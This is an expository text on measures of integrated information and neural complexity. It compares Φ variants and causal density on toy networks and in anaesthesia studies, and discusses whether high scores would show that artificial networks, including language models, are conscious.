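The two partitions of the full set gave almost equal values, with the atomic one slightly higher. The 15-neuron subset gave values about ten times lower, though they mostly followed the same changes from day to day. The subset might therefore be good enough for tracking one animal over time, but we can learn little about the whole recording from its value. The two full-set values could both be wrong despite agreeing, because both partitions could miss the same weak cut.

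Approximations of Φ can be checked against the exact value only in small networks. Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested approximations of the 2014 version of Φ, and rougher substitutes for it, on networks of three to six units. They point out that some substitutes had already succeeded in practical applications, although nobody had shown that they measured integrated information as the theory defines it.

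### Software, and the largest networks

Seth's toolbox calculates causal density, and other free software calculates several versions of phi. PyPhi, a Python package, calculates the 2014 version exactly. PhiToolbox calculates measures from time series, and *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics* (2022) uses it to calculate Φ* and Geometric Integrated Information for pairs of signals. Two signals can be cut in only one way, so pairs need no search over possible cuts.

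Gamez's program, SpikeStream, simulates spiking networks, using a graphics card if one is available, and has separate tools for analysing liveliness and state-based φ. The version he wrote for his doctorate could simulate up to 100,000 neurons, but he later gave the limit for Tononi's algorithms as about 20.

Phi in its full sense, with every cut examined, can be computed for networks of up to around 20 units, and its value can be verified only up to roughly the same size. The exceptions are the XOR grids of 2008, whose φ follows from a formula at any size, and some networks for which a researcher can work out part of the answer by hand.

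*Iconic Training and Effective Information* (Aleksander and Gamez, 2009) calculates the effective information of a network of 9,604 neurons arranged in a 98 × 98 grid, like the pixels of an image. Aleksander and Gamez trained the network on four portraits so that it would settle into one of them from any starting state. The network has 2^9604 possible states. If a quarter of them lead to each portrait, reaching a portrait reduces the uncertainty about the starting state from 9,604 bits to 9,602. The network therefore generates 2 bits of effective information, the same as naming one of four equally likely options.

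When the researchers cut the connections per neuron from 32 to six, two of the portraits merged into a single final state, which generated only 1 bit.

When the network had local connections in 5 × 5 patches, random starting states led to mixtures of the portraits, and 30 trials produced 30 different results. Aleksander and Gamez couldn't calculate the information in this case, but the birthday problem gives a rough estimate. If there were fewer than about 150 equally likely final states, 30 trials would have less than a 5% chance of producing no repeats, so each final state probably generated more than 7 bits. The network that had failed to learn its portraits properly scored higher than the one that succeeded.

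All of these figures measure the information that the whole network generates. To get φ, one would have to subtract the information that the parts generate at the weakest cut, and nobody can find that cut by inspection in a network of 9,604 neurons. Gamez calculated a Φ of 103 for his robot's network, using a method that he could check only on eight units.

### Units and time steps

The researcher must first decide what counts as a unit and how long a time step lasts. For example, one simulation of two unconnected exchange pairs, A with B and C with D, still with 10% errors, can be described in three ways.

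| Elements | What each element does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | copies its partner | two complexes, 1.06 bits each |
| AB, CD | determines its own next state | no complex |
| AC, BD | copies the other element | one complex, 2.12 bits |

In Tononi's terms, the same simulation would contain two subjects, none or one. The grouping into AC and BD looks artificial here, but researchers make the same kind of choice when they divide a simulated cortex into columns or areas, and they know less about which connections matter.

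The time step makes as much difference. Time-series Φ for the exchange pair is 1.06 bits if one records every step and zero if one records every second step. The 2003 Φ also depends on timing, in its case on when the researcher reads the response. In Gamez's robot, eye commands took 11 steps to reach the visual layers, so a calculation using only the previous step would show no influence along those connections.

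A short time step also limits the score that spiking neurons can reach. If one records only whether a neuron fired in each step, a neuron that fires at random five times a second has 0.05 bits of entropy per one-millisecond step, but 0.97 bits per 100-millisecond step. A measure based on actual activity can't get more information from a neuron than this entropy.

The 9,604-neuron network also shows the effect. Because it settles gradually, Aleksander and Gamez calculated the information between its starting state and its final state several steps later. If its rules were deterministic, the states that lead to a portrait in one step would all be among those that eventually lead to it. The single-step figure would therefore be at least as high, and might be hundreds of bits instead of 2.

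The study of learning animals set the time step separately for each condition, at around half a second. This suits the signals, but differences in Φ between conditions may come partly from the different time steps.

Tononi's rule is to use the time scale at which Φ is highest, and later versions of his theory choose the units in the same way. This replaces the researcher's judgement with a calculation, but ten neurons can be grouped into units in 115,975 ways, and each grouping needs its own search for every length of time step considered.

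## Do the measures agree with one another, and do they track consciousness in brains?

The score that one measure gives a network can change with the choice of units or time step. Even when these are fixed, choosing a different measure can change the score just as much. The exchange pair, in which A copies B and B copies A, is an example. The table gives its scores with the usual 10% copying errors and with perfect copies. In the perfect case, the pair starts in state 01 and alternates between 01 and 10 forever.

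| Measure | 10% errors | Perfect copies |
|---|---|---|
| C_N | 0 | 0.5 |
| C(X) | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity Φ (2003) | 1.06 | 2 |
| State-based φ (2008) | 1.06 | 2 |
| Time-series Φ | 1.06 | −1 |
| Causal density | 1 | undefined |
| Weighted causal density | 1.02 or 0.49 | undefined |

The first five rows are in bits. Weighted causal density is 1.02 with one past step in the model and 0.49 with more.

When copies sometimes fail, C_N and C(X) do not detect the influence because it takes a step to arrive. The three versions of phi agree because the pair's activity already contains, in equal proportions, the patterns that a researcher would inject. The causal density of 1 means only that both possible links exist. If 40% of copies failed, a long enough recording would still give a causal density of 1, but φ would drop to 0.06 bits.

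Perfect copying strengthens the influence, so capacity Φ and state-based φ reach their maximum of 2 bits. It also leaves the pair with only two states, in both of which A and B have opposite values, and C_N and C(X) measure this as dependence. But the recording no longer shows that the units affect each other. Two units that had no effect on each other and flipped their own values at every step would produce the same recording, and their φ would be zero. A measure that uses only the recording has to give both pairs the same score, and time-series Φ gives both −1.

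### The comparison of 2006

Seth, Izhikevich and colleagues (2006), in *Theories and measures of consciousness*, compared neural complexity, the 2003 version of phi and causal density. Two of the four authors had a stake in the result, since Edelman had helped devise neural complexity and Seth had proposed causal density. Tononi was not an author.

They thought that two features of consciousness, its differentiation and its integration, could be quantified, but they distinguished between complexity across a system's parts in space, over time, and across the levels of a hierarchy. They expected some other aspects of consciousness to resist quantification, so they concluded that a satisfactory theory would probably combine quantitative and qualitative elements.

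Seth and colleagues objected most strongly to Φ. The 2003 procedure replaces the output of one part of a network, A, with noise to measure its effect on another part, B, but the definition doesn't consistently specify when the noise takes effect. If A's state at the moment of measurement is noise that has not yet reached B, then A and B are independent, and Φ is zero for every network that runs in discrete steps. Seth and colleagues therefore assumed that the noise replaces A's output on its way to B.

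Φ also depends on which variables are used to describe a network, even when the choice doesn't change the network's behavior. For one simple network, Φ provably equals the number of units if the variables are the units' summed inputs, but never exceeds 2 bits if they are the units' on–off outputs.

Continuous signals also cause problems for Φ. Two strongly coupled oscillators that always stay in phase have a Φ of twice the entropy of their phase, which is infinite because a phase can take infinitely many values. One could instead use the entropy formula for continuous variables, which makes the entropy the logarithm of the oscillators' period. For a period of a tenth of a second, Φ is then 13.3 bits with time measured in milliseconds and −6.6 bits with time measured in seconds.

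The plain version of causal density ignores how strong the links are, and a few very strong links can dominate the weighted version. In a ten-unit network, one link with a G of 3 adds about as much to the weighted score as 35 links with a G of 0.086, the strength of the links in the sparse network discussed earlier.

Seth and colleagues expected the choice of variables and units to affect all three measures. They are right about variables, but rescaling a signal changes neither C_N nor causal density, because the scaling factors cancel. They also point out that only Φ is meant to be the amount of a system's subjective experience. The other two can be useful statistics even if they depend on how a researcher describes the system, but it is hard to see how the amount of experience could depend on that description.

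They concluded that no single measure captures the complexity of conscious systems, and suggested that a combination might do better. But a researcher who combines measures has to decide what to do when the scores conflict, as they do for the exchange pair.

### Rankings in small simulated networks

In *Causal density and integrated information as measures of conscious level*, Seth, Barrett and Barnett (2011) compared the two measures on simulated networks and found similarities and differences. They considered both measures good candidates for tracking conscious level.

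Researchers then proposed more measures of integrated information, but NeuroBanter's *Be careful what you measure* notes that nobody had compared them systematically on anything but trivial systems. *Measuring Integrated Information* compared six candidate measures, including causal density, on eight-unit networks with linear Gaussian dynamics. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses. Only some reflected dynamical complexity, meaning that a system's parts are both segregated and integrated.

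The measures disagree mainly because they define integration differently. Approximation is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because a computer can examine all 127 bipartitions of an eight-unit network and calculate the covariances of a linear Gaussian network exactly from its wiring.

A network of two linear units shows how rankings can reverse. Each unit receives 0.4 times its own last value, 0.4 times the other's last value, and noise with variance 1. Only the correlation between the two noise signals changes, as if an outside influence reached both units at once. The scores are in nats, with time-series Φ calculated over one step.

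| Correlation of the noise | C_N | Time-series Φ | Weighted causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | −0.45 | 0.03 |

C_N rises tenfold because shared noise makes the units more alike. Causal density falls because each unit's past already contains most of the information the other could add. Time-series Φ also falls, to below zero. Capacity Φ would be the same in all three rows because the wiring is the same. The network with the most shared noise therefore ranks first on C_N and last on causal density and time-series Φ, and would tie with the others on capacity Φ.

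The rankings agree in simpler cases. Every measure is zero for units with no connections and no shared input. The rankings diverge again when a network is in separate pieces. Two unconnected exchange pairs and a ring of four copying units have the same causal density, and both have a C_N of zero, but phi is zero for the pairs and 1.06 bits for the ring.

### Early evidence from brains

None of these calculations can show which ranking tracks consciousness, but recordings of brain activity made as people and animals lose and regain consciousness can provide evidence.

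In a PubMed search, Sarasso and colleagues found 182 human studies that used complexity-related measures to study consciousness, the earliest from 2005. The studies covered sleep, anaesthesia, epilepsy and brain injury. Every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found lower complexity in the unconscious ones. Complexity stayed high during REM sleep, when people often dream, and under ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive, though they often report vivid experiences afterwards. Some of these measures distinguish conscious from unconscious brain-injured patients accurately enough that practice guidelines recommend them.

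Sarasso and colleagues trace this work to the proposals of the 1990s. But their evidence is for a broad family of measures, including entropies, fractal dimensions and statistics of network graphs, and does not show that C_N, phi or causal density tracks consciousness. Researchers may also be less likely to publish results for a measure that fails, which would make the evidence look more unanimous than it is.

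In *Estimating integrated information with TMS pulses during wakefulness, sleep and under anesthesia*, Balduzzi (2011) connected phi itself to recordings. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse applied to the scalp triggers activity in the cortex, and electrodes record how that activity spreads. Balduzzi concluded that neurons' tendency to flip between active and silent states in early sleep and under anaesthesia drastically reduces the brain's ability to integrate information. The pulse is an intervention, as Tononi's definition requires, but it disturbs only one patch of cortex and can't produce every possible pattern of activity.

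The first results for Granger causality were less encouraging. Barrett and colleagues (2012) found that Granger causality between two regions near the brain's midline increased in most people when they lost consciousness under propofol. Two regions are too few for a meaningful causal density, but a measure that tracks consciousness should have decreased.

### Anaesthesia in four species

*Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest direct test so far and covers several measures. It uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, recorded from 15 people, five macaques, four marmosets and 43 mice while awake or under one of six anaesthetic treatments.

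One of the measures, called Φ_2008, subtracts the parts' information from the whole's, as Barrett and Seth's time-series Φ does. Balduzzi and Tononi's original φ is a relative entropy, which can't be negative, so the problems with Φ_2008 don't automatically apply to it.

Luppi and colleagues attribute the negative values to double counting. If two regions carry the same information about the future, Φ_2008 subtracts it twice. Their revised measure, Φ_R, adds this "persistent redundancy" back once.

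Persistent redundancy is often defined as the smallest of the four mutual informations between either unit's past and either unit's future. With this definition, the three values of time-series Φ for the two linear units, 0.09, −0.20 and −0.45, become Φ_R values of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.03, which rank the networks in the same order as causal density. For the perfect exchange pair, Φ_R is zero instead of −1, which is more sensible but still far from the φ of 2 bits, because the recording contains no evidence that the units affect each other.

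The table shows how the measures changed under anaesthesia.

| Species and drugs | Φ_R | Φ_2008 | Causal density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: sevoflurane | fell | no change | fell |
| Macaques: sevoflurane, propofol, ketamine | fell | no change | no change |
| Marmosets: sevoflurane, propofol, isoflurane | fell | rose | no change |
| Mice: halothane, medetomidine–isoflurane | fell with halothane only | rose | rose in the only comparison that differed |

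Φ_2008 was also negative in several of the datasets. Causal density, which Luppi and colleagues calculate as a sum of transfer entropies, correctly fell in anaesthetised people but, unlike Φ_R, didn't rise again when they recovered.

Causal density and Φ_R overlap because both include information that passes from one region to another. Causal density also includes information that starts in one region and ends up in both, which Φ_R leaves out. Φ_R includes information about the regions' joint future that neither region's future reveals alone, which causal density leaves out.

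### Waking an anaesthetised macaque

Anaesthetics also change breathing, heart rate and blood flow, any of which could affect an fMRI signal. To separate these side effects from the loss of consciousness, Luppi and colleagues used recordings from macaques in which researchers had stimulated the central thalamus through implanted electrodes, partly waking the animals while they were still receiving propofol.

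Φ_R increased at both 3 and 5 volts. The increase was larger at 5 volts, which also had the largest effect on arousal. Causal density didn't change significantly. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, a nearby site, had no effect on behaviour. It had no detectable effect on Φ_R at 5 volts but produced a small, significant increase at 3 volts, so Φ_R can rise slightly without any visible sign of waking.

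Luppi and colleagues then tested how well four measures together predicted each animal's score on an arousal scale from 0 to 11. The four were Φ_R, Φ_2008, causal density and net information flow, which is high when more information passes between regions in one direction than in the other. Together they explained 57% of the variance in scores. Φ_R accounted for 51% of the explained variance, or about 29% of the total. This was more than twice the share of net information flow, the next best predictor.

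### How far to trust the revised measure

Luppi and colleagues had a stake in Φ_R, which they call "our revised measure". Luppi had proposed it in earlier work with Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas and others. An earlier study by the same group had found that propofol and brain injury both reduce integrated information between a shared set of cortical regions.

Other measures give similar results. Integrated information calculated from electrodes in macaque brains fell in sleep and under anaesthesia, and rose when thalamic stimulation woke the animals. The integration–segregation difference, which compares how efficiently a network connects distant regions with how tightly it clusters, also falls in anaesthetised people. Like Φ_R, it changes most in the visual and movement areas. These results support the general idea, but the best confirmation of Φ_R would be a test by researchers who had no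 part in devising it.

Φ_R fell in macaques under ketamine, but the studies that Sarasso and colleagues reviewed found high complexity in people under ketamine, who often report experiences after they wake. If the macaques were having similar experiences, Φ_R was tracking their ability to respond and not their consciousness. Nobody knows whether they were, because macaques can't report their experiences. Luppi and colleagues mostly describe anaesthesia as a loss of interaction with the environment, and say that consciousness is "presumably" lost as well.

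The whole-brain score is also an average of Φ_R over all pairs of regions, not a phi for the whole brain. If a brain of 100 regions is divided into two halves, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs cross between them. If every pair contributed equally, cutting the halves apart would reduce the average by only about half, while any phi based on the weakest cut would fall to zero. As a check, Luppi and colleagues calculated Φ_R for 2,000 random sets of six regions, each split into two groups of three. The effects were stronger, and Φ_R now fell significantly under both treatments in mice.

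fMRI usually takes an image only every second or two, while Tononi expects phi to peak at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The failure of Φ_2008 and causal density may therefore be partly due to the slow recordings. For the same reason, the success of Φ_R is only weak evidence that it tracks consciousness at the time scale that matters most to the theory.

### From brains to artificial networks

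Time-series Φ and causal density are among the few measures practical to compute on artificial networks of useful size, and researchers proposed both as measures of conscious level. If they can't reliably distinguish a waking brain from an anaesthetised one, a high score on either is poor evidence that a network is conscious. The causal density of Seth's head-and-eye controllers, for example, still measures something about how their signals interact, but its link to conscious level now needs independent support. Better results with faster brain recordings could restore some confidence in that link.

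By contrast, capacity Φ, the measure behind Gamez's score of 103, has not been tested this way. Computing it would require replacing the output of half a living brain with noise, which nobody can do.

A measure that tracks consciousness in brains would still need more support before anyone applied it to machines. The anaesthesia studies compare brains of the same kind in two states, and at least the human participants are certainly conscious in one of them. A lower score under anaesthesia shows that complexity accompanies consciousness in such brains. Koculak and Wierzchoń (2022), in *How much consciousness is there in complexity?*, point out that complexity could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. Critics of Tononi's theory suggest that the measures capture efficient information processing, which many unconscious systems may also perform.

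The score can also change while a person stays fully conscious. Koculak and Wierzchoń describe an fMRI study in which awake people watched television noise, a film with its parts in random order, and the same film in its proper order. Their brain activity was least complex during the noise and most complex during the film in its proper order. Other studies found no such effect, and most had few participants. If the effect is real, a machine might score higher only because its input is richer.

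Luppi and colleagues also calculated Φ_R for simulated brains, and the results show how hard it is to interpret the score outside a living animal. A macaque model tuned to waking activity, with extra inhibition distributed according to randomised maps, scored about 0.009. Another macaque model, which included thalamic connections and was tuned to anaesthetised activity, scored 0.048, about five times higher, because the two models were built differently.

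Comparisons within one model are safer but still not straightforward. Simulated stimulation of the central thalamus raised the score of the anaesthetised model from 0.048 to 0.148. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus raised it nearly as much, to 0.135, although the same intervention didn't wake a real macaque.

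## Would a high score show that an artificial network is conscious?

The answer depends on how a theory relates the measure to consciousness. In Tononi's theory, Φ is the quantity of consciousness, so any system with enough of it is conscious, whatever it is made of and whatever it does. The dynamic core hypothesis is the weaker claim that high complexity is necessary for consciousness. A brain loses consciousness when its complexity collapses, but a network could score high and still lack something else that consciousness requires.

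For Edelman, that something else includes a history. His theory of neural Darwinism describes a brain that nobody programs and that has to work out what its signals mean by acting in the world. In Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*, George Reeke, who co-wrote the 2006 comparison of measures, likens measuring consciousness with one number to measuring an economy by its gross domestic product. The number gives the size but leaves out details, such as the feeling of past, present and future. On this view, a low score can count against a machine being conscious, but a high score can't show that it is. Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because C_N is zero for the exchange pair, whose units do nothing but influence each other.

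Gamez doesn't take a side. He predicts only that, if Tononi's theory is true, certain neurons in the robot's network are conscious at a given moment. Such a prediction can be correct even if the network has no experience. In his 2018 book *Human and Machine Consciousness*, Gamez argues that before believing these predictions, researchers have to test the theory on systems that they assume to be conscious and that can report their experience, which for now means ordinary adult humans. A theory that passes can support a believable conclusion about a robot, though nobody can check that conclusion directly.

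In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, who work within Tononi's theory, similarly say that confidence in the theory's conclusions about infants, octopuses and machines should grow with its success in healthy adults. By that standard, the early measures warrant little confidence so far, since the brain evidence for causal density is mixed and nobody has tested capacity Φ on a brain.

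### A simple network with unlimited Φ

If enough Φ is sufficient for consciousness, a critic can look for a system that has a great deal of Φ and that hardly anyone would call conscious. Seth and colleagues built one on paper in 2006. It is a Hopfield network with n units, in which every unit connects to every unit, including itself:

x_i(t+1) = Σ 2^j f(x_j(t)), for j from 1 to n

Here x_i is the summed input to unit i, and f(x_i) is the unit's output, which is +1 if x_i is zero or more and −1 if it is negative. Every connection leaving unit j has weight 2^j, so every unit receives the same sum, and all units are identical after one step.

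The last unit, n, has a weight of 2^n, while all the other weights add up to 2^n − 2, so the sign of unit n determines the sign of every unit. Without outside input, the network settles within two steps, with all units at the same large positive value or all at the same large negative value, and after that it only stores one bit.

Its Φ is nevertheless n bits. The weights work like place values in a binary number, so every combination of outputs produces a different sum. With three units, the weights are 2, 4 and 8. If random noise replaces the outputs of units 1 and 2 while unit 3 stays positive, unit 3 receives 14, 10, 6 or 2, each equally often. Each value corresponds to one combination of the two random outputs, so the effective information is 2 bits. In the other direction, noise in unit 3 makes units 1 and 2 either both positive or both negative, which adds 1 bit, for a total of 3.

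At any cut, the k units on one side send k bits across, and the n − k units on the other side send n − k bits back. Every bipartition gives a total of n bits, so there is no need to search for the one with the lowest total. A smaller set of units has a lower Φ, which makes the whole network the main complex. A thousand units would have a Φ of 1,000 bits.

Defenders of Φ could object that the score depends on an odd description of the network, in terms of its units' summed inputs. The units send one another only their signs. Whether unit 3 receives 14 or 10, its output is +1, so the difference has no further effect. If the variables are the units' outputs instead, the network's Φ can't exceed 2 bits. But Tononi's own rule is that the right scale of description is the one with the highest Φ, which seems to favour the summed inputs. Seth and colleagues argue that this rule is unusable in practice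 if Φ can grow without limit in such a simple class of networks.

State-based φ deals with this network better. Suppose the network has settled with all its outputs positive. Its state shows only that unit n was positive at the previous step. Unit n's own state is enough to show this, because its connection to itself outweighs all its other inputs. The remaining units provide no information when noise replaces unit n's signal. The parts therefore account for all the information, and φ is zero.

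The network would also be very hard to build. With 50 units, the weights would range from 2 to about 10^15, and each unit would have to detect the smallest weight's contribution even when it was added to the largest. If units could distinguish only 1,000 levels of input, the shared input could carry about 10 bits in each direction. Φ could then not exceed about 20 bits, however many units the network had.

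These replies defend later versions of the theory against this particular network, but not the claim that Φ is sufficient for consciousness. The φ of the XOR-gate grids that Balduzzi and Tononi described in 2008 also grows without limit, and those grids use plain binary units and no enormous weights.

### Tononi accepts the conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued on his blog that, if Φ measured consciousness, a large enough circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which repair errors in stored or transmitted data, would be far more conscious than a human being. His argument used expander graphs, networks that have relatively few connections but no weak cut, because any way of dividing them severs many links. Φ depends on the weakest cut, so an expander's Φ can grow in proportion to its size.

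Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* reports that Tononi accepted the conclusion in his reply and added that an expander isn't necessary, because a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious too. The same gates in a single row would have a tiny Φ, because cutting the row in the middle severs very few connections. The Hopfield network would presumably not have troubled Tononi either, except for the question of which description of it to use.

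Tononi defended the conscious grid partly by arguing that a theory should answer to facts instead of intuitions, since people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. Aaronson replied that researchers have no agreed definition of consciousness to test intuitions against, so the word gets its meaning from clear cases, such as awake people, who are conscious, and rocks, which are not. He compared a theory that contradicts these cases to a new thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. People would conclude that the thermometer was wrong.

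The comparison works well for awake people and rocks, but a vast grid of gates may be a less clear case. People probably feel sure that the grid isn't conscious because it does nothing intelligent, and Tononi denies that intelligent behaviour is the right evidence.

Aaronson's best point is about the cerebellum, which Tononi's theory predicts is unconscious. Tononi counts this prediction as a success, treating the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as an established fact. But removing someone's cerebellum shows only that *their* experience continues without it. The cerebellum might have had its own experience. If common sense can't rule out a conscious grid, it can't rule out a conscious cerebellum either, and the theory then gets no credit for the prediction.

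A narrower version of Tononi's claim is still defensible. Patients' reports show which parts of the brain contribute to their experience, and the theory deserves some credit if it identifies those parts correctly. But this evidence compares parts of the human brain with each other, so applying the result to a grid requires the further assumption that the same quantity matters in every system.

Tononi also gave a positive reason to think the grid is conscious. Someone looking at a blank wall experiences many locations, each left or right of others, above or below them, near or far. He argues that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations, and that a two-dimensional grid does so whether its elements are on or off. Aaronson replied that a rope also looks structured, with every point to the left or right of every other, yet a row of gates has no experience according to Tononi's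 theory. Aaronson later apologised if he had seemed to suggest that Tononi thought a wall must be conscious because seeing one is a rich experience. Even if Tononi is right about what seeing a wall requires, his argument shows at most that spatial experience needs a grid-like mechanism, not that such a mechanism is enough to produce experience.

Aaronson also couldn't see how Tononi's basic postulates lead to Φ rather than some other quantity, and he asked why the formula had changed so often if the postulates determined it. A 2021 critique, *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argues that Φ measures how effectively a network with differentiated parts spreads information through the whole, and that Tononi mistakes this for consciousness itself. If so, a high Φ in a grid would correctly measure how effectively the grid spreads information, but would not show that it is conscious.

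### The neurons or the computer

Gamez calculated a Φ of 103 for simulated neurons and rated the computer running them separately. Tononi and his colleagues later insisted that only the physical hardware should be scored.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch argued that a simulated brain has only a simulated Φ, just as a computer simulation of a giant star doesn't bend space-time around the machine. To find out whether the computer is conscious, they argued, one should analyse its transistors and how they affect one another. They suspected that it would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

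In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues tested this suspicion on a computer small enough to analyse. They started with a system of four units, P, Q, R and S, which forms a single complex, and designed a 117-unit computer to simulate it. The computer has registers that hold the current state of the simulation, a stored table of which state follows which, a multiplexer that looks up the next state, and a clock. It takes eight updates to simulate one step of the original system, and it reproduces the same sequence of states.

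The whole computer has an integrated information of zero under the 2023 version of the theory. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, the computer's causal structure stayed simple and much the same, even though the two simulated systems had very different causal structures. Marshall and colleagues add that grouping the 117 units into larger components doesn't help, because the groups don't correspond to the simulated units and the computer funnels its signals through bottlenecks.

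*Only what exists can cause* (2022) concludes from this result that the computer as a whole isn't a real entity, only an aggregate of "dust", but the calculation covers only one small design. Marshall and colleagues argue that the design can be extended to simulate a system of any size and would remain fragmented, which is plausible for machines built the same way. Commercial processors have billions of transistors and many parallel parts, far too many for an exact calculation. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether quantum computers or neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous systems, could have a high Φ, and they propose to analyse a model of a neuromorphic computer next.

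If they are right, none of the scores calculated for simulated networks, including Tononi's own 74-bit network from 2004, applied to the machine running the simulation. The scores describe physical networks that somebody could build with the same wiring. The predictions about experience in Gamez's files would then apply to a physical copy of his network, not to SIMNOS.

In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) criticises the theory's implication that a human-level AI on an ordinary computer is necessarily unconscious. He uses variations on a thought experiment like Gamez's brain chip, except that engineers replace a person's neurons gradually, and asks at what point the person's consciousness would disappear.

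Under Tononi's theory, the answer depends on how the engineers replace the neurons. If each neuron is replaced by its own device, wired like the original, the person's causal structure might survive at the scale of whole devices, provided that each device meets the theory's requirements for a unit. If one central processor takes over all the neurons, that structure would not survive. The person would report the same experiences in both cases. Shanahan thinks people should wait until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious. He neither rejects the theory outright nor defends functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on what a system does.

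### Networks that run one way

Gamez's network and the exchange pair both contain feedback, but in many artificial networks signals run only from input to output. In a three-unit example, A switches on or off at random at each step, and B and C each copy A's previous state with a 10% error rate. B and C never affect A.

| Measure | Score | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| C_N | 0.21 bits | B and C agree 82% of the time because they copy the same unit |
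| Causal density | 0.33 | two of the six possible links, A→B and A→C, are significant |
| Capacity Φ (2003) | 0.53 bits | separating B from the others cuts off 0.53 bits in one direction and nothing in the other |
| State-based φ (2008) | 0.10 or 0 bits | B and C together say slightly more about A's past when they agree |
| Φ (2014 version) | 0 | some cut always makes no difference |

The scores for C_N and causal density are unsurprising because neither measure tests for feedback. The 2003 Φ is above zero because it adds the two directions together, as it did for Tononi's two loop-free networks of 2004.

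Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, changed the test for integration. They cut a system in one direction, replacing the signals from one part to another with noise but leaving the signals in the opposite direction alone. Φ is the smallest difference that any such cut makes. In the three-unit network, B and C have no connections to A, so a cut in that direction makes no difference and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for any other one-way network, because the network can always be divided into two parts with no signals going from one to the other. The 2023 version gives the same result because it takes the smaller of a system's integration over causes and its integration over effects, and A has no cause inside the network.

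The earlier version of the theory therefore gave one-way networks of any size some consciousness and the revised version gave them none, although no one had done new experiments on such networks. The 2014 paper calls these systems true "zombies" because they can behave exactly like conscious networks.

A network with feedback that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unfolded into one without feedback. The unfolded network has a copy of all the original units for every step, and each copy sends its signals to the next one instead of back to itself. The robot recording that Gamez analysed lasts 905 steps, and his network has 17,544 neurons, so the unfolded version would need about 16 million neurons. Given the same input and noise, it would move the robot's eye in the same way, but its Φ would be zero under the 2014 version of the measure.

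SelfAwarePatterns' *The unfolding argument* (2019) summarises an objection from Adrien Doerig and colleagues. Any output of a network with feedback can also come from a one-way network with a Φ of zero, and any output of a one-way network can come from a network with feedback and an arbitrarily high Φ. Experiments on consciousness rely on what subjects say and do. Since both kinds of network can produce the same outputs, no experiment of that kind could show that feedback matters to consciousness.

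*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* describes three small systems that each work as an electronic tollbooth, opening a gate after eight valid coins. They behave identically but break up into complexes differently, so under the theory they are not equivalent in experience. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) uses a similar tollbooth to argue against the theory. The designer has to give each of the eight internal states a binary label, and this seemingly arbitrary choice determines whether the finished circuit contains feedback, which the theory requires for consciousness.

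A defender can point out that different labels lead to physically different circuits, so the circuits can differ in experience without contradiction. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) adds that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults can confirm from their own experience that their reports are accurate, and an unfolded substitute would have no such confirmation. This is a fair defence of studying feedback in humans, whose brains certainly have it, but it doesn't help determine whether either of two tollbooths is conscious.

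### Scores for language models

A transformer language model falls between the two kinds of network. To choose the next word, or token, it passes signals one way through a stack of layers. It then adds that token to its input and runs through the layers again, so its output feeds back only through the text. Researchers have still applied later measures derived from phi to the activity inside such models.

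Li (2025), in *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*, applied the 2014 and 2023 versions of integrated information theory to representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The text came from tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Li found no significant indicators of consciousness, but did find some interesting patterns when analysing the data by position and reordering.

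The null result is weak evidence about whether the models are conscious. Both versions of the theory require the probability of every transition among a set of discrete units, ideally found by intervening in the system, and exact calculation is possible only for a handful of units. A representation consists of thousands of continuous numbers, so the formula can only be applied to a drastically reduced version of what the model computes. Tononi's group would also object to scoring representations, because they belong to the program and not to the chips. A positive result would have faced the same objections. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, describes the results of such approaches as "negative or inconclusive" and recommends leaving measures of consciousness to neuroscientists who study living beings.

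Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, including Shanahan, Luppi and Mediano, asked a different question in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026). They used the framework from which Luppi's revised phi comes. It separates redundancy, information that either of two units provides alone, from synergy, information that only the two together provide. In the earlier example of three coins, the first two show synergy because you have to see both to know how the third lies.

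The units were attention heads, components that each decide which earlier words to draw on. In one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, subnetworks among which the model divides its work. The other models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model prompts from six categories of cognitive task and let it generate 100 tokens for each.
2. At every token, record the overall size of each head's output as a single number.
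3. Calculate the synergy and redundancy that persist over time for every pair of heads, and average each head's values over all its pairs.
4. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract one rank from the other.

Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, and those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Luppi had found a comparable division in human brains, where sensory and movement areas are more redundant. In Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies throughout training, the pattern was missing at the start and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone doesn't produce it.

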